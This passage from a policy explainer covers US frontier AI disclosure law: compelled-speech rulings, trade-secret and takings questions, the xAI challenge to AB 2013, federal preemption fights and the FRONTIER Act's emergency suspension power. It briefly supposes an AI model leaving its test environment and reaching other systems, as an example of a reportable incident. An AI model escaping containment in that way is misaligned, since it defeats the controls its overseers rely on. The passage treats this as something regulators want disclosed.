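The risk report requirement failed because companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that the panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, so a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change the result.

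### Three kinds of AI disclosure

None of these rulings concerns SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but they suggest how a court might approach such laws. Judges in New York hearing a RAISE Act case would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 62.5% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Lawmakers could require the developer to publish that score, to publish its opinion on whether the model raises the risk of a biological attack, or to report confidentially to an agency.

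#### Publishing a test result

A score is a fact about the company's own product, like a drug's price or a factory's emissions. If the model is on the market, the state has a good argument that the score is commercial speech. The state would then have to show that publishing scores directly advances a substantial interest, such as telling customers and investors about the product's dangers.

A developer could object that a bare score is misleading, but lawmakers could largely answer this by letting companies add their own explanations.

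Compelled disclosure is harder to defend for a model that nobody can buy yet, because the model's score has no obvious connection to a sale. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that companies announce major new capabilities in unreleased models would face this problem. The state could reply that investors care about those models. In *Sanchez*, according to the National Law Review, the judges treated a company's disclosure of its own emissions as commercial speech partly because the figures bear on investment.

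#### Publishing an opinion about catastrophic risk

SB 53's requirement that large developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk is the hardest disclosure duty to defend. These assessments involve predicting what third parties might do with a model, so the summaries resemble both climate-risk reports and reports on third parties' emissions.

California could reply that SB 53 only requires a company to summarize assessments under its own framework. But the judges in *X Corp.* gave little weight to a similar argument, and SB 53 also requires large developers to have a framework. A better reply is that whether a model can help make a pathogen is a scientific question, unlike what counts as hate speech, although how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment.

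Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a stronger interest than in the earlier cases, because preventing mass deaths matters more than informing social media users. The state could have more difficulty showing that no less restrictive law would work. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges in *Sanchez* suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. By that reasoning, California might find it easier to defend a law that restricts dangerous models than one that makes companies give opinions about them. That would be odd, because legislators chose disclosure as the lighter burden.

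The state would also need evidence that disclosure reduces the harm it targets. The judges faulted California for offering no evidence that reports on third parties' emissions reduce those emissions, and nobody has measured how much AI reports reduce catastrophic risk.

Lawmakers could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring companies to report what they did rather than what they believe. For example, a developer might have to report that it set a threshold of 60%, that the model scored 62.5%, and that it ran further tests before release. Such a report would resemble the explanations of past price increases that the court allowed Oregon to require. It would also be more informative than a general statement that the risk is low.

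#### Reporting to an agency in confidence

The easiest disclosure duty to defend is a confidential factual report, such as an incident report stating when a model left its test environment and which systems it reached. Writing for the majority in *Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh noted that laws commonly require reports to government agencies, including on chemicals and injuries from medical devices. Two other federal appeals courts have held that such reports are not compelled speech unless they force someone to express a political or ideological message. Koh favored that approach, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to adopt it because the Oregon law survived either way.

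As *NetChoice* shows, confidentiality does less to protect a disclosure law from a free speech challenge when the law requires companies to give opinions. The quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are therefore more vulnerable to such a challenge than incident reports, especially since the models they cover may not be for sale.

An agency could also collect reports and publish them itself. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had gone to charity. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the fundraisers' financial filings. If developers filed their transparency reports with California's Office of Emergency Services and the office posted them, SB 53 would look more like the Oregon law, and readers could find the reports in one place.

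### Why lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree mainly about how broadly to define commercial speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet regulation, thinks the Supreme Court is increasingly signaling that all compelled corporate speech is commercial speech. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) notes that *X Corp.* did not take that approach. Goldman also has reservations about the alternative, the *Zauderer* test, which he calls "undertheorized and lightweight".

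Defining "commercial" very broadly would leave companies with little protection against compelled disclosure. The judges in *X Corp.* imagined a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want to know, but their interest can't be enough to make the information commercial.

A narrow definition of commercial speech could also give companies stronger protection against a lighter disclosure duty than against a heavier one. Koh pointed out that a duty to include price increases in every television advertisement would probably count as commercial speech, while a duty to put the same figures in one annual report might not.

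The Ninth Circuit's distinction between facts and opinions is a reasonable compromise for disclosures about emissions and prices. It works less well for AI because a useful capability report has to include some judgment about what the test scores mean.

### The challenge to California's training data law

The Ninth Circuit is considering a case about AI disclosure itself. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI available in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover details such as the data's sources and owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. Developers don't have to release the data or their models' weights.

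xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on generalizations about the industry and had not shown what made its own datasets distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the summaries the law required, which made it harder to argue that compliance would reveal anything valuable. The judge did not make a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional.

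xAI appealed. At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of its case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 by comparing it to an ingredient label. If the court accepts something like that comparison, California will have a stronger case for making developers publish test results, which are also facts about a product. The ruling would help much less with SB 53's risk summaries, because they require an opinion about danger, which AB 2013 does not.

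A victory for xAI on free speech grounds could weaken SB 53. If a description of a model's training data isn't commercial speech, a score for the model's hacking ability might not be either. A victory on trade secret grounds would probably matter less, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, and publication ends the protection. A developer's training methods or private test questions could qualify. So could a test result showing that an unreleased model could do something rivals had not thought possible.

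The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It then asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could publication be a taking? |
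|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose health and safety data | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation, and the Court would not block the law.

By this reasoning, a developer that releases a model after a disclosure law takes effect has accepted the law's terms. SB 53 is easier to defend on this point than AB 2013, which also applies to systems that developers released before the legislature passed it.

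But the government can't always treat permission to sell a product as compensation for disclosing its trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. The lead opinion reasoned that the state had offered the companies nothing of value in return, since they were already free to sell cigarettes there. An AI developer could make the same argument if a law forced it to disclose trade secrets about a chatbot it was already free to sell.

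The Ninth Circuit was less receptive to the takings argument in *Stolfi*. Oregon can publish a drug maker's trade secrets if the public interest requires it, and PhRMA argued that any use of this power would be a taking. The court instead considered the economic effect, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of these supported striking down the whole provision. Judge Bea agreed with this part of the result because Oregon's trade secret laws had long included a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

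### What redaction and confidential filing can solve

The state AI laws let developers redact trade secrets, so a company would struggle to show that the reporting requirement alone takes its property. A takings dispute is more likely if officials challenge a particular redaction and try to force publication.

Confidential filing also mostly avoids the problem, but a promise of secrecy can bind the state later. If California repealed the public records exemption for incident reports and published those it had already received, it might have to compensate developers under *Monsanto* for any trade secrets in them. Applying the repeal only to future reports would be safer.

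Oregon's experience shows how trade secret protections can weaken a disclosure law. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report. PhRMA put the number of claims at over 10,500 by December 2023. As of the August 2025 ruling, the state had never published anything that a company had claimed as a trade secret. Some of those claims were surely valid, but companies have little reason to be selective if officials never reject a claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would have the unredacted text and could review a random sample of claims without publishing any secrets.

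Neither protection fully answers the free speech objection. A company that redacts its trade secrets may still have to publish an opinion it doesn't want to give. If a court struck down SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without it. In *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit left that question to the trial judge.

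## State laws or a single national rule

The FRONTIER Act would set national disclosure rules for frontier developers and displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. Congress can do this because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Lawyers call the displacement preemption, and proposals for AI have taken three forms:

| Form | What it does | Example outside AI |
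|---|---|---|
| Moratorium without a replacement | Stops states from regulating, with no federal rule in their place | The 1998 ban on new state taxes on internet access |
| Federal ceiling | Sets a federal rule that states may not exceed | Nutrition labels on packaged food |
| Federal floor | Sets a federal rule that states may exceed | The minimum wage |

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and another state gives them 24 hours. Under a ceiling, the deadline is 72 hours everywhere. Under a floor, it is 72 hours in California and 24 hours in the stricter state. Under a moratorium, developers have no deadline.

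### One rule or many

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. On December 1, 2026, he argued for a standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He pointed to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He said that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses and that some services might leave the strictest states.

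Frontier developers don't yet face conflicting state requirements. The three state laws share most of their wording, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. State laws could still diverge as more states pass their own.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers AI laws of every kind, so it provides almost no information about the cost of frontier disclosure. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, and only one of the three frontier disclosure laws, SB 53, had been enacted when it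 published the estimate.

A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. A state can't run classified tests or stop a model's use nationwide. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle these risks. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

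Fiefia also defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. Illinois is a good example because it required outside audits after California and New York had dropped them. Its first audits won't begin until 2028, so if Congress imposed a ceiling in 2027, it would end that experiment before it produced results.

At the same event, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), suggested a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would set aside a state law only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. Companies would then not face contradictory requirements, though they might still have extra duties in some states.

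### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

House Republicans first tried a ten-year moratorium. Their 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Negotiators cut the period to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The provision contained no federal safety standard to replace the state laws.

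President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. A president can't preempt state law by executive order, as Butler pointed out at the time, so the order relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action.

The attorney general had to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have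 hastened the change, though Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it. By late November, the task force had not produced a court ruling.

**Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband program.

Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications, so its authority over AI models is doubtful. A year later, Broadband Breakfast did not list such a standard among the main federal attempts to override state laws.

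The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about preemption. The statement described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement would not bind courts even if the commission made it final.

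The White House has had more success with political pressure. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

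The December order also called for recommendations to Congress on a law that would preempt conflicting state rules (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The White House published them on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press lists the main requests as protecting children, preventing surges in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these would require developers to disclose what a frontier model can do. On frontier disclosure, the recommendations were therefore closer to a moratorium on state rules than to a national rule.

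### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would create federal frontier rules much like the states' own and, in exchange, bar states for three years from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not affect privacy, consumer protection and other laws of general application, or rules on how companies deploy AI and how people use it.

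In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said she would accept preemption only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard", since preemption without one would amount to a moratorium. She wanted the ban on state laws to expire in December 2029 so that Congress would have to review its work. She cited Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a warning because Congress never had to reconsider it.

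The boundary between development and deployment would have been hard to draw. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so California could have argued that the duty concerned deployment. But the report describes assessments the developer made before the release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have federalized the three states' frontier laws and also displaced AB 2013, California's training data law. That would have given xAI the outcome it was seeking in its court challenge to AB 2013.

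Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption clause. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Democrats who chair a House commission on AI, including Rep. Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

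On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, released polls in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening state AI protections, Gizmodo reported. The question used in Obernolte's district referred to his "efforts to weaken" California's laws, wording likely to raise the share opposed.

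### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public a week earlier, as the kind of incident companies should not keep to themselves.

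#### What states could no longer do

The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office, states would keep laws of general application, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what states themselves buy and use.

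This change won over Public Knowledge, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reported in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which favors mandatory audits, also endorsed the bill but wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but he also saw flaws to fix and doubted that Congress would pass it soon. Both comments appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that leaves out opponents and does not quote CCIA.

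The word "new" might mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at the three existing state laws. The summary also mentions no expiry date, so the clause could last much longer than the one in the June draft, though it is narrower. Trahan had defended that draft's sunset as a way to force Congress to return to the subject.

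AVERI's concern about timing is serious. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and preemption took effect at once, the federal minimum requirements for frameworks would not be due until December 28. The first federal compliance audits would start in July 2028, six months later than those in Illinois. If the Commerce Department missed its deadlines, the gap would be longer. Congress could avoid this by preempting each state duty only once the matching federal rule is in force.

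If the bill became a permanent ceiling on state law, it would strengthen some rules, such as the duty to report stolen model weights, and weaken others. States would probably lose their broad bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's employee protections would be more likely to survive, because retaliation is not one of the three subjects the clause covers.

#### The power to suspend a model

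Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a model's development or use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access.

The process would work as follows:

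1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
3. The final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
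4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington, D.C.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the disclosure rules, and willful violations would be crimes. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

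These limits would be a clear improvement on the unpublished export control directive that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency that cited a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, could argue that it did not need an emergency order.

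The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also has a weakness in its rules on evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who published no methods could skip the assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would know the most about the model, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

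#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the House could combine the bill with the rest of the package for a floor vote in December. Eleven bills carrying most of that package had cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

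By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It had not become law by early December. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when the session ends in early January expire, and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

### The competing proposals

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would change the preemption clause to override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal bill does, leaving stronger ones in force. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of the November report that Lau and colleagues cite.

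In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the rules that states have developed and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same subjects the FRONTIER Act covers, according to Baker Botts.

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
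|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Ceiling on three subjects | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Introduced in the House |
| Trahan's revision | Floor | Unclear without the full text | Summary only |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Ceiling on frontier safety | Nobody | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ceiling on some subjects | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Early private draft |

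OpenAI's plan would reveal more about capabilities than the state laws do. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. But if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan, in her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, so that companies still wouldn't have to wait indefinitely.

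Khan also warns that Congress can preempt state law in a single sentence, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests. If preemption came first, state laws would stop applying before the federal system worked. OpenAI's blueprint would delay preemption until the federal framework is "in place", but a framework could exist on paper long before CAISI could evaluate anything.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order that the developer can challenge afterward, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a judge before acting. That need not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But officials would need persuasive evidence at the start of an emergency, and they might have little if the model had never left the company.

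A federal floor is harder to apply here than with the minimum wage, because somebody has to decide which law is "more protective". California's incident deadline is slower than the FRONTIER Act's, but its ban on false statements is broader. Courts could compare whole statutes, which would make the outcome hard to predict, or individual provisions, which would leave developers following a mixture of state and federal rules. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming the state provisions that survive and letting the Under Secretary rule on later ones. Federal medical privacy rules already leave stricter state protections in force, so a floor is workable, though companies dislike the extra complexity.

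The Senate bill that goes furthest on disclosure is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment and to provide information about their models on request. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require companies to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, losses of control and failed safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies would have to report a dangerous capability even if it had not yet caused harm, but the framework is not yet a bill. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models.

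### After the November 2026 elections

In January, Democrats will take over both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a federal floor more likely than it was in the summer, when any bill needed Republican leaders to schedule a vote. One new member, Scott Wiener, wrote California's SB 53 and will be able to vote on whether Congress should override it.

Democrats' majorities are too small for them to act alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan may be able to pass her revision through the House without Obernolte, but those Republican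 votes would then be harder to find.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out. As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal law should preempt state laws, according to the Associated Press. Nat Purser of AVERI told the AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because state laws were putting pressure on it.

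The President would still have influence over the FRONTIER Act after signing it, because his Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes its rules and would decide whether to issue an emergency order. An administration that disliked the law could write weak requirements or rarely enforce them. If the federal law were a ceiling, states could not make up for that with stronger rules, although their attorneys general could still sue under the federal law. A floor would let states do both, which is the best reason to prefer one while nobody knows how well the federal system will work.

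If Congress passes nothing, the states will keep setting the binding rules. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, which gives new frontier AI bills a better chance of passing. Trump can still have his task force challenge state laws in court and pressure individual legislatures, as he did in Utah, but he can't repeal a state law.
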